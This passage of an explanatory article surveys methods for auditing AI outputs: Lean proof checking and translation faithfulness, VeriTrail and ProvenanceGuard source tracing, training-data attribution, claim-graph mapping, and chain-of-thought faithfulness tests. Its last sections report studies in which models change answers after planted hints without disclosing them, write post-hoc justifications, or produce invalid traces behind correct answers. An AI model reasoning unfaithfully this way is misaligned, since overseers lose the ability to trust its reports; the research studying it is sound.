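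Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that does not have to be written by hand. They fitted a statistical model to the order of the step names, ignoring the content, and used it to find unusual traces. On the formula tasks, the third of traces that one version of this model scored as most typical were right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the least typical third. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rule-based tasks, however, its more typical traces were right less often, though the difference was not statistically significant. This method can miss mistakes that a language model makes habitually, because traces containing them look typical.

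### When software checks every inference

A proof assistant checks every inference without relying on a language model. The writer has to express the definitions, the theorem and the entire proof in a formal language. In Lean, the proof assistant that AI researchers mostly use, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved.

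A writer can leave a gap in a Lean proof by typing "sorry". Lean's manual describes a command that reveals any such gap, in the proof or in anything it relies on, by listing the axioms behind the theorem. PARC searches its graph for inherited errors in much the same way, but its links and verdicts are less exact than Lean's because they come from a language model.

The kernel also lets people check an argument they do not fully understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his own. According to slides that the Lean project published in 2026, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. This case gives stronger support than the experiments with small models to the idea that a checker can know less than the author. The team still had to know enough to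 write the argument in Lean.

In 2026, AI systems took over much of that writing. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

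The theorem held up, but the work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom considered another 34 departures from the published record serious enough to call noteworthy. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list is complete. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the 1986 proof depended, so that proof fails (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the Unbalanced Group Theorem a different way.

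This is the strongest example so far of what a path check can find. Anyone who judged only the final statement would have correctly called it true and missed the false assertion, which had been in print for 40 years. The classification rests on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, so the published proof of the classification had a gap until somebody supplied a replacement.

Anyone can in principle repeat such a check, but it may take a very large computer. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also from 2026, is 13 million lines long and uses 29,511 smaller theorems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check the proof independently. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

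### The theorem and the written argument

A Lean proof establishes its theorem, but not that the article it was translated from is correct, because the translator may have repaired or replaced the article's argument. Scientific American reports that the AI systems of one company, Math, Inc., can detect and correct minor errors in papers. That helps a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a reader who wants to know whether the paper is right needs a list of the corrections.

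In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

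The same thing happens on a larger scale. OpenAI published a paper proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version of the proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, which makes it a weaker claim, and its proof uses a slightly different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean has not checked the paper's lemma, but they do not say that the lemma is false. They also argue that no program can solve the problem of faithful translation in general. People can still check a particular translation, as this comparison shows.

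An auditor who wants Lean to check a written argument has to translate it closely. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a powerful prover might find its own way from a to c, which leaves both written steps unchecked. The translator might also change a step's meaning, perhaps by dropping a condition or reversing an implication.

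FaithSieve therefore breaks a proof into small steps and scores each translation before relying on it:

faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

Each score runs from 0 to 1. A translation that preserves the conclusion but only half of the premises gets at most √0.5, or about 0.71. If the score is too low, the system revises the translation and tries again. Using GPT-5.4, FaithSieve correctly located the first error in the proof, or correctly found no error, for 81.43 per cent of 350 olympiad-level problems, compared with 72.29 per cent when the model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5 and 75.0 per cent. Some of the gain may come from dividing up the proofs, which helped in earlier experiments that used no formal logic. The faithfulness scores are also judgements about meaning, which Lean cannot check.

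A system that checks proofs through Lean can also reject correct ones. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system of this kind on 137 proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Experts considered 56 of them fully correct, but the system marked 11 of those as containing an error and four as incomplete. Such mistakes do more harm if developers use Lean's verdicts to train other checkers, as in *LeanPRM* (2026).

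### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Even someone who cares only about the theorem needs to know which theorem Lean checked. Lean's manual says that an accepted proof is meaningful only if the reader trusts the imported libraries and believes that the formal statement means what it was intended to mean.

Xena illustrates the problem with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The formal statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

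The opposite error is more dangerous. If the translator had added a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Two lines are easy to read, but the formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups. When Xena's post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeds. If a mistake had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and nobody could have proved it. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were so broad that it let extra groups onto the list.

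Sometimes the formal statement clearly differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

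Software can check a formal proof so that a person needs to read only the statement and its definitions. Lean's Comparator tool takes a statement from one file and a proof from another and checks that the proof establishes that statement using only permitted axioms. It can also run a second, independently written kernel, which is useful because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a November 2026 translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, links every formal definition and theorem to the original passage so that readers can compare them.

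Mathematicians at least have precise definitions to compare. Before Lean could check the claim about the clinic's booking system, somebody would have to define what it means for the system to work, and the clinic's staff might disagree on the definition.

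## How can a claim be traced to where it came from?

Logic software can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody still has to find out where the premises came from. In the clinic example, only someone who compares the figure of 180 with the register can find the mistake. That comparison is easy if the model read the register itself, but harder if the figure passed through a chain of summaries, because it could have changed at any step.

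Metropolitansky and Larson developed a method at Microsoft Research called VeriTrail. It traces a claim back along such a chain, using a graph of the texts involved.

### Working backwards from the final text

Each text in the graph has a stage number, from 1 for the source passages up to the highest number for the final text. A separate tool, Claimify, extracts the claims from the final text and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself. VeriTrail then checks the claims one at a time, starting with the texts that were direct inputs to the final text and working back towards the source passages.

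In each round, a language model first lists the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that some part of the claim is true or false. A program discards any number that matches no sentence, which prevents the model from inventing a quotation, though it can still choose an irrelevant sentence. The model also writes a short summary of the evidence.

The model then gives an interim verdict:

- fully supported, if a careful reader would infer the whole claim from the evidence without outside knowledge
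- not fully supported, if the evidence contradicts some part of the claim, only weakly implies it or does not address it
- inconclusive, if the evidence is ambiguous or conflicting

The model receives the full text of any source passage that yielded evidence for this verdict, but only its own summary of the evidence from intermediate texts. It needs the full source passage because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" would not identify the man or the company on its own.

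The verdict determines which texts VeriTrail checks next. If the claim is fully supported or the verdict is inconclusive, it checks the inputs of only the texts that supplied evidence. If the claim is not fully supported, it checks the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something. The search ends when no unchecked texts remain or after q "not fully supported" verdicts in a row, where q is chosen by the user.

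To find where an error entered, VeriTrail identifies the last round in which an unsupported claim still had full support, and names the stage of the texts that supplied the evidence in that round. Suppose an automatic monthly summary turned the register's 150 into 180, and the model worked from the summary. The summary supports "visits rose by 60" in the first round, but the register doesn't support it in the second, so the error probably began in the summary. If every round up to the limit finds no support, VeriTrail attributes the error to the final text. It names no stage if the claim was never fully supported and some of the verdicts were inconclusive.

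### One claim with support and one without

Microsoft's system GraphRAG answers questions about large collections of documents in six stages. It splits the documents into passages, then has a model describe the people, organisations and other things in each passage, and the relationships between them. The model merges descriptions of the same thing from different passages. It then writes reports on groups of related things, drafts partial answers from the reports, and combines those into a final answer.

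In an article about VeriTrail, Metropolitansky traces two claims through a small graph of this kind. One is that legislators have tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the United States.

| Round | Texts checked | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two partial answers | North Carolina's General Assembly is considering a cap on insulin prices, a sign that insulin adds to the cost of diabetes supplies. | fully supported |
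| 2 | two reports | The assembly is considering a cap. | fully supported |
| 3 | three descriptions | The description of the assembly mentions the proposed cap. | fully supported |
| 4 | one passage from the source | A speaker named Stein mentions the legislation. | fully supported |

A user can check this claim by reading four sentences. The trail also shows how the claim became broader. The source sentence concerns a single proposal in one state, while the final answer refers to legislative efforts in the United States. VeriTrail accepts that inference, but a reader interested in federal law would see from the trail that the answer contains no evidence about it.

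The other claim is that the difficulty of repairing electric car batteries contributes to weak car sales in China. In the first round, VeriTrail found a sentence in a partial answer stating that battery disposal and repair "may also contribute" to weak sales, and another about junkyards and repair shops. Neither mentioned China. In the second round, it found a sentence in a report stating that such problems influence the electric car market in China, but it didn't mention weak sales. The verdict was "not fully supported" both times. Because q was set to 2, VeriTrail stopped searching after the second verdict and attributed the error to the final answer.

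The final answer seems to combine the two statements and drop the word "may". However, the search ended at stage 4, so VeriTrail never checked the original articles, one of which might support the claim.

### Tests on novels and news

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets because they found no existing one that kept all the intermediate texts. For the first, older OpenAI models summarised 22 novels section by section, then summarised the summaries. Claimify extracted 734 claims from the results, of which people had labelled 14 per cent as not fully supported. For the second, GraphRAG answered 20 questions from 1,479 news articles, and people labelled 26 per cent of the 560 claims in its answers as not fully supported. A novel's graph contained about 71 texts on average, while a news question's graph contained about 114,000.

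The researchers compared VeriTrail with several simpler methods. In the retrieval method, a search program finds the 15 source passages most similar to the claim, and a model judges the claim against them. In long-context judging, a model judges the claim against the whole novel or news collection at once. All the methods in the table used the same instructions for the verdict. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

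| Method | Novels, macro-F1 | Novels, balanced accuracy | News, macro-F1 | News, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0% | 84.6% | 76.6% | 83.0% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5% | 83.6% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Retrieval | 69.6% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 61.1% | 60.8% | 49.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, whole source | 60.7% | 58.2% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

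VeriTrail and the retrieval method both used GPT-4o here. Long-context judging did badly; GPT-4.1 mini, for example, detected only 17.7 per cent of the unsupported claims about the novels. On the news questions it was at a disadvantage, because only about 80 per cent of the articles fitted into its input. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current model would judge a claim when given a whole book.

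A further experiment on part of the data suggests that VeriTrail's lead on the novels came from having a model read the texts and choose the evidence, rather than from its graph. The researchers kept the backward search but replaced the model that selects evidence with the retrieval program. On the novels, this hybrid scored 61.5 per cent, worse than plain retrieval at 66.6. On the news questions, it scored 77.7 per cent at its best setting, between plain retrieval at 72.2 and the full method at 81.2. For the novels, the graph's contribution was to record the route, which none of the rival methods does.

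The full method is also expensive. With GPT-4o, checking a claim cost $0.90 to $2.12, depending on the dataset and q, while retrieval cost $0.12 or less. Human annotation cost $1.65 to $2.41 per claim. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriTrail cost only $0.09 to $0.14 per claim and still outperformed the rival methods.

### When to stop looking

Raising q from 1 to 3 increases macro-F1 on both datasets, but it also makes VeriTrail miss many more unsupported claims. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and exclude claims with inconclusive verdicts.

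| Outcome | q = 1 | q = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Novels: unsupported claims caught, of 96 | 83 (86.5%) | 68 (70.8%) |
| Novels: supported claims wrongly flagged, of about 610 | 105 | 22 |
| News: unsupported claims caught, of 127 | 114 (89.8%) | 71 (55.9%) |
| News: supported claims wrongly flagged, of about 390 | 93 | 13 |

With q at 1, VeriTrail flags a claim after a single unfavourable verdict. More than half of the claims it flagged in the summaries of novels were actually supported. A higher q gives the model more chances to find support that it missed, but also to accept weak evidence.

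Which setting is better depends on the user. On the news questions, lowering q from 3 to 1 catches 43 more unsupported claims but raises 80 more false alarms. That trade-off might suit a lawyer checking a brief but not someone skimming a news digest. The two summary measures also rank the settings differently. Balanced accuracy falls on both datasets when q rises, by almost seven points on the news questions.

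VeriTrail may have been right about the path in some of the false alarms. Suppose the clinic's monthly summary left out June, and a model that saw only the summary wrote that June had 150 patients. The register supports the figure, so a human labeller comparing the claim with the source will mark it as supported. But the model cannot have taken the figure from the summary and may have guessed correctly. VeriTrail would flag the claim with q at 1 and probably accept it with q at 2, once the search reached the register. The human labels record only whether the source supports a claim, so they cannot show how often this happened.

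### How far to trust the trail

Metropolitansky and Larson examined 60 of VeriTrail's errors on each dataset. Some came from poorly reasoned verdicts. For example, one claim described a character as eager to reunite with her husband Harry. The evidence showed only that she was eager to see Harry, but the model inferred that he was her husband.

Other errors came from selecting too little evidence. A news source reported that Nike's clothing volumes had fallen in a region that a heading several lines earlier identified as North America. The model selected the sentence but not the heading, then rejected the claim because the evidence didn't name the region. VeriTrail also had trouble with a claim that three women's stories in a novel were interconnected, because the connections were subtle and scattered through the book.

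VeriTrail's account of where errors enter has been tested less rigorously than its verdicts. In the novel summaries, it attributed 47 per cent of the unsupported claims it caught to the middle layer of summaries, 32 per cent to the final summary and 20 per cent to the first layer. In GraphRAG, the most common source was the reports on groups of related things, at 41 per cent. Different versions of VeriTrail produced similar distributions, but this only tests consistency, because versions of the same method could agree on the wrong stage.

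VeriTrail also treats the source as correct, so it never attributes an error to stage 1 and will pass a claim that rests on a clerk's typing mistake. The arrows record only which texts the model received. The next section covers whether the model used them.

### Supported by which source?

VeriTrail checks whether a claim is supported anywhere in the source material. That is enough for a summary of one novel, but not for an answer that names its source, as answers from AI agents often do. An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools such as databases and search engines, and it may combine results from several tools in one answer.

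Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *ProvenanceGuard*. An agent writes that, according to the patient's chart, the drug empagliflozin reduced a mortality measure. The finding comes from a clinical trial whose abstract the agent had retrieved, and the chart does not mention it. A checker that pools all the evidence will find support in the abstract and pass the claim. A doctor who believes the claim will think that a finding about other people came from this patient's record.

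The verifier ProvenanceGuard keeps the output of each tool separate. It divides the answer into claims and matches each claim to the source whose text is most similar in meaning. A small model then estimates whether that source entails the claim. A statistical classifier combines this estimate with other signals, such as whether the numbers in the claim appear in the source, to determine whether the claim has support. Finally, ProvenanceGuard compares the matched source with the one the answer names or implies. If any claim fails, ProvenanceGuard blocks the whole answer.

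The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard on 361 claims from 40 runs of a medical agent. It blocked 138 of the 139 unsupported claims, but also 67 of the 222 supported ones. Its F1 score for blocking was 0.802. MiniCheck, a checker that ignores which source the evidence comes from, scored 0.783, and the difference was not statistically significant. ProvenanceGuard also identified the correct source for 85.8 per cent of the claims that had one, but it never had more than two sources to choose from.

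A second test had many similar sources, such as charts of different patients with the same condition. ProvenanceGuard remained good at blocking unsupported claims, with an F1 score of 0.846. But it chose the correct source only 50.3 per cent of the time, and got both the source and its relation to the claim right 22.9 per cent of the time. When the candidates included the wrong patient's chart on the same topic, it got both right 12.7 per cent of the time.

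These results matter because ProvenanceGuard detects a wrong attribution by comparing the source an answer names with the source it selects itself. If its selection is wrong half the time, the comparison is unreliable. Checking the claim directly against the named source would avoid this problem, but it would not show where a misattributed claim came from, and many answers name no source.

The researchers could not use the agent's own runs to measure how often wrong attributions occur, because each run used either a single kind of source or two closely related ones. They therefore wrote 50 test answers, each attributing a fact from the chart to the literature or the reverse. ProvenanceGuard caught all 50, but each contained one obvious swap, so the result shows that the mechanism works on easy cases.

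The results of automatic repair also need careful interpretation, because an answer can always pass a check for unsupported claims by making no claims. In a larger set of 281 runs, ProvenanceGuard blocked 173 answers, and all 173 passed after repair. In 144 of them, the repair replaced content it could not verify with a cautious statement that made no factual claim.

The records that such audits depend on are still patchy. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to final answer. Few of the works report logs that would reveal tampering. The survey also recommends a separate label, "candidate", for links that show only that text flowed from a source towards a claim, because the source may have contributed to the claim without supporting it.

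### When there is no document

Often a model answers a question without being given a document. The claim must then come from the model's training, or from combining things it learned there. An auditor can search the training data only if the developer has made it available.

In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches the training text of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned that wording from the passage, but not that the passage produced the answer, and a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents.

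A model usually rephrases what it has learned, so an auditor also needs to find documents that support an answer in different words. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) tests this with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Because the facts are invented, the researchers know which article each one comes from. They also wrote decoys on the same topic that leave out the fact needed for the answer.

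Across nine open models, the best ordinary search method placed the right article among its first ten results 35.0 per cent of the time on average. A ranking model trained for the task raised this to 52.2 per cent. So even in a small collection where every fact comes from a known article, an auditor who reads ten candidates will miss the right one almost half the time. Real training data contains far more documents, many of which repeat one another's facts and errors. Finding a supporting document there shows that someone had written the claim before, which is useful to know but does not show that the claim is true.

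### Mapping a conversation

In a long conversation, a claim may have no source other than an earlier remark by the user or the model. *Slimemold* (justinstimatze, 2026) describes a small open-source tool for finding such claims when other claims rest on them. The tool maps how claims depend on each other, and it already works inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Scholion, the proposed system for research documents, would draw similar maps.

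Every few turns, a Claude model extracts the claims from the conversation and labels the basis of each one, such as research, observation, deduction, the output of a language model, or "vibes" for a claim that someone simply asserted. It also records which claims support, depend on or contradict which others. An ordinary program then searches the resulting graph of claims for weak points, including unsourced claims that support two or more others and chains of three or more claims that nobody questioned. The tool passes its findings to the assistant, and the user doesn't see them.

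The developer's main example is a conversation that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published in 2022 to argue that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Slimemold extracted 40 claims and 51 links from it. Eight claims rested on the unsourced premise that no conclusive test for sentience exists. Another five rested on the premise that LaMDA has an inner life, and seven on the premise that it can learn faster than most people. The only evidence for either of these last two premises was LaMDA's description of itself.

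Slimemold produced this result without assessing whether LaMDA was sentient, which is the attraction of a structural audit. It flagged the premise that no conclusive test for sentience exists because nobody in the conversation gave a source for it. The missing source is not evidence against the premise, which many people who reject Lemoine's conclusion would accept.

When the developer ran Slimemold on its own documentation, the tool flagged the sentence explaining that Slimemold uses a language model to extract claims. The sentence is true, and the developer is in the best position to know, but it has no citation. The developer acknowledges that closely argued essays have the same problem, because the tool treats nearly every uncited statement of fact as unsourced.

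The later documentation for *Slimemold* by justinstimatze reports a test on televised political debates in which people had marked the claims and the links between them. Slimemold found 64 of the 84 claims (76 per cent) and 15 of the 29 links (52 per cent). People had marked only 10 per cent of the links it drew. Its F1 score for links was therefore about 17 per cent, far below the 50 per cent target that Scholion's engineer set, although the two tests would use different material.

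The developer considers the 10 per cent figure misleading, because the people who annotated the debates marked only strict inference and conflict, while Slimemold is designed to include looser connections, such as a shared topic. This is a fair defence of the map, but it weakens the findings drawn from the map. When Slimemold reports that eight claims depend on a premise, a reader will assume that all eight would lose support if the premise were false, but some may only be about the same subject.

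Slimemold's output also varies from run to run. When the developer had it analyse the same documentation five times with identical instructions, the number of claims it labelled as definitions averaged 29, with a standard deviation of eight. Users should therefore rerun the analysis before acting on an alarming finding.

A correct map is useful only if it changes what people do. The developer tried the same seven-turn conversation three ways, with a user who kept building on unsourced ideas about consciousness and mathematics. With neither written instructions nor Slimemold, the assistant joined in enthusiastically and was suggesting journal submissions by the fourth turn. With written instructions to challenge unsourced claims, it objected strongly and finally told the user to stop. With Slimemold, it raised doubts from the second turn and ended by running a simulation, which supported one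 part of the user's idea and showed that the rest was premature.

The developer ran each version only once and calls the results anecdotes. The version with written instructions and no graph also corrected the user, so Slimemold's apparent advantage was its gentler tone. In another incident, Slimemold flagged an AI assistant's unsupported statement about database files. The developer reports that the person working with the assistant acted on the statement anyway and lost data.

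## Did the model rely on the reasoning it wrote?

Suppose the clinic's manager asks how many more patients came in June than in May, and adds, "I think it was about 30." The model quotes 120 and 150 from the register, subtracts, and answers 30. Every step has support, so this trace should pass all the audits described so far. But the model may have taken the number from the manager's remark and then written a subtraction to match.

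If the manager only wants to know the rise, it doesn't matter whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote, because the register confirms the rise. It matters a great deal if the manager wants the model to do the same job unsupervised every month, because a model that copies guesses will be wrong whenever the guess is wrong. The audit shows that the argument is sound, but the manager needs other evidence before trusting the model.

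A model can also write correct reasoning and then give a wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that counts the r's in "strawberry" by listing letters and keeping a running total. In longer traces the working stayed correct, but the final answer came out as 6 or 8. An auditor who checked only the steps of the count could rightly approve all of them and miss the error.

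*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a trace can fail to reflect what produced the answer, each of which needs a different test.

| What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification for it. | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and look for any mention of it in the trace. |
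| The model has to write something to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. | Damage or remove parts of the trace, and see whether the answers get worse. |
| The model hides its real reasoning in the choice or order of words. | Reword the trace without changing its meaning, and see whether the answers get worse. |

Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers publishes results for all three. Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness tests but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report it systematically.

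### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model disclosed what influenced its answer.

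*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 per cent of those that contained one. In these runs, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, at 39.7 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

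These rates are imprecise because they depend on the scoring method. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between methods fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. The rates also vary with the kind of hint. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

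Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports newer measurements. In some of its tests, researchers introduce a change, such as a hint, and a second model reads Astra's reasoning trace and tries to tell whether the change influenced the answer. Averaged over all the tests, Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty.

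But in two of the tests, the gap remained when the researchers compared traces of equal length. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. In one of these tests, on health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the planted change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which someone auditing only the traces would have missed.

The UK's AI Security Institute also measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra can solve without writing any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, which rates problems by how long they take people, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can solve a problem without writing any reasoning, a derivation that comes with the answer may be there only for the reader, who can still use it to check the answer.

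### Correct answers after invalid traces

If a model fails without writing a trace, writing one must help it, but perhaps not through the meaning a reader finds in the trace. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes, where software can check whether a whole trace is valid. They trained small models from scratch on mazes, each paired with a correct path and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. The record lists each square the algorithm considered, with its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. Given a new maze, the model had to write such a record and then the path.

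A program replayed each record and rejected any that contained an illegal operation, such as moving into a wall. The table shows results for a model trained on 50,000 mazes, grouped by the length of the record A* needs to solve each maze.

| Mazes | Correct paths | Valid traces among the correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Easier than in training | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| As hard as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
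| Harder | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| Hardest | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Every training record was correct, but on the hardest mazes nearly half of the model's correct paths came after an invalid trace. A single error makes a trace invalid, and longer traces are more likely to contain one, so some decline in validity is unsurprising.

In a stronger test, the researchers trained another model on 500,000 mazes, each paired with the record for a different maze. This model found a correct path in 83.3 per cent of new mazes, compared with 79.9 per cent for a model trained on the right records and 10.0 per cent for a model trained on paths alone. None of its traces were valid. So writing a trace greatly improved accuracy, even though the trace had nothing to do with the maze. According to *Position* (2025), accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that the models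 benefited from a consistent pattern to imitate.

Reinforcement learning does not reliably fix this, since it usually rewards only the answer. For a model trained on a second type of maze, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of those correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. On the first type, validity stayed at about 97 or 98 per cent. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a similar finding that training on checkable answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

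The maze models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they further trained an ordinary language model, Qwen3 8B, on the same data. The results show that a trace can help a model even if it is meaningless to a reader, but they don't show how often this happens when a large model reasons in English.

### Changing a premise and running the model again

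Reading a trace cannot settle whether the model relied on it, so researchers look for other evidence. Some draw attribution graphs of the computation inside the model. Others change part of the input or the trace and see what else changes, which often doesn't require access to the model's internals.

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tests whether a reasoning step depends on a premise by changing one premise at a time and running the model again. The test uses ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words and known proofs. A typical step reads: "Since bonkuses are bunkuses and Stella is a bonkus, Stella is a bunkus." To check whether this step depends on the premise that bonkuses are bunkuses, the audit replaces "bunkus" with a new word, "zqbunkus", throughout the premises. If the step now concludes that Stella is a zqbunkus, the audit counts a dependency. As a control,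 the audit also rewords the premise without changing its meaning. If that also changes the conclusion, the audit does not count a dependency.

Nakamura ran the audit on 50 problems that GPT-4o had solved correctly. Among the comparisons that the software could score, the audit found 150 of 183 real dependencies and reported 39 that did not exist. That gives a recall of 82.0 per cent, a precision of 79.4 per cent and an F1 score of 0.806.

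The paper also reports a recall of 100 per cent, but this figure excludes the 33 dependencies that the audit missed. Excluding them also raises the F1 score from 0.806 to 0.885. Precision is 79.4 per cent either way, so about one reported dependency in five is false. Of the 39 false reports, 36 arose because GPT-4o's output varied slightly between runs, even at the setting meant to prevent this. Running each test three times and taking the majority result might remove many of these errors.

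All 33 misses involved premises such as "Stella is a bonkus". When the audit changes "bonkus" to "zqbonkus" everywhere, it still follows that Stella is a bunkus, so the audit reports no dependency even though the step needs the premise. Nakamura describes 33 of the 50 problems as showing a "right answer, wrong reasoning" signal, but every one of those signals comes from this flaw in the audit and is not evidence that GPT-4o reasoned badly. A step that quotes "Stella is a bonkus" as its basis but keeps its conclusion after the renaming is not evidence of bad reasoning either. When Nakamura renamed the word in that premise alone, which breaks the chain, the step's conclusion did change.

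With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the audit reported no false dependencies, and 49 of its 50 misses had the same cause. But simply comparing the text before and after the change worked equally well.

A changed conclusion shows that the written step responds to the premise, but not that the final answer depends on the step. A model that merely copied names from the premises into its conclusions might also pass the test.

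### Resampling a trace sentence by sentence

To find out whether a step affects the answer, researchers have to change the trace. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) do this one sentence at a time in *Thought Anchors*. They cut the trace just before a sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times, which usually produces a different sentence at that point. They discard continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original, then compare the remaining final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

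The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. If P(a) is the share of runs that reach answer a without the sentence and Q(a) is the share with it, then

importance = Σ P(a) × log[P(a) ÷ Q(a)]

where the sum covers every answer. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of answers move apart.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten competition mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so fully analyzing one takes more than 14,000 continuations. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than sentences that carried out calculations.

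In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20, but the answer is 19 because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which sharply raises its chance of reaching the right answer. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that the sentence begins.

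So on these problems, the answer did depend on parts of the trace. But the researchers had chosen problems the model solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, where a change of plan can easily change the answer. On a problem the model always solves, few sentences could have a measurable effect.

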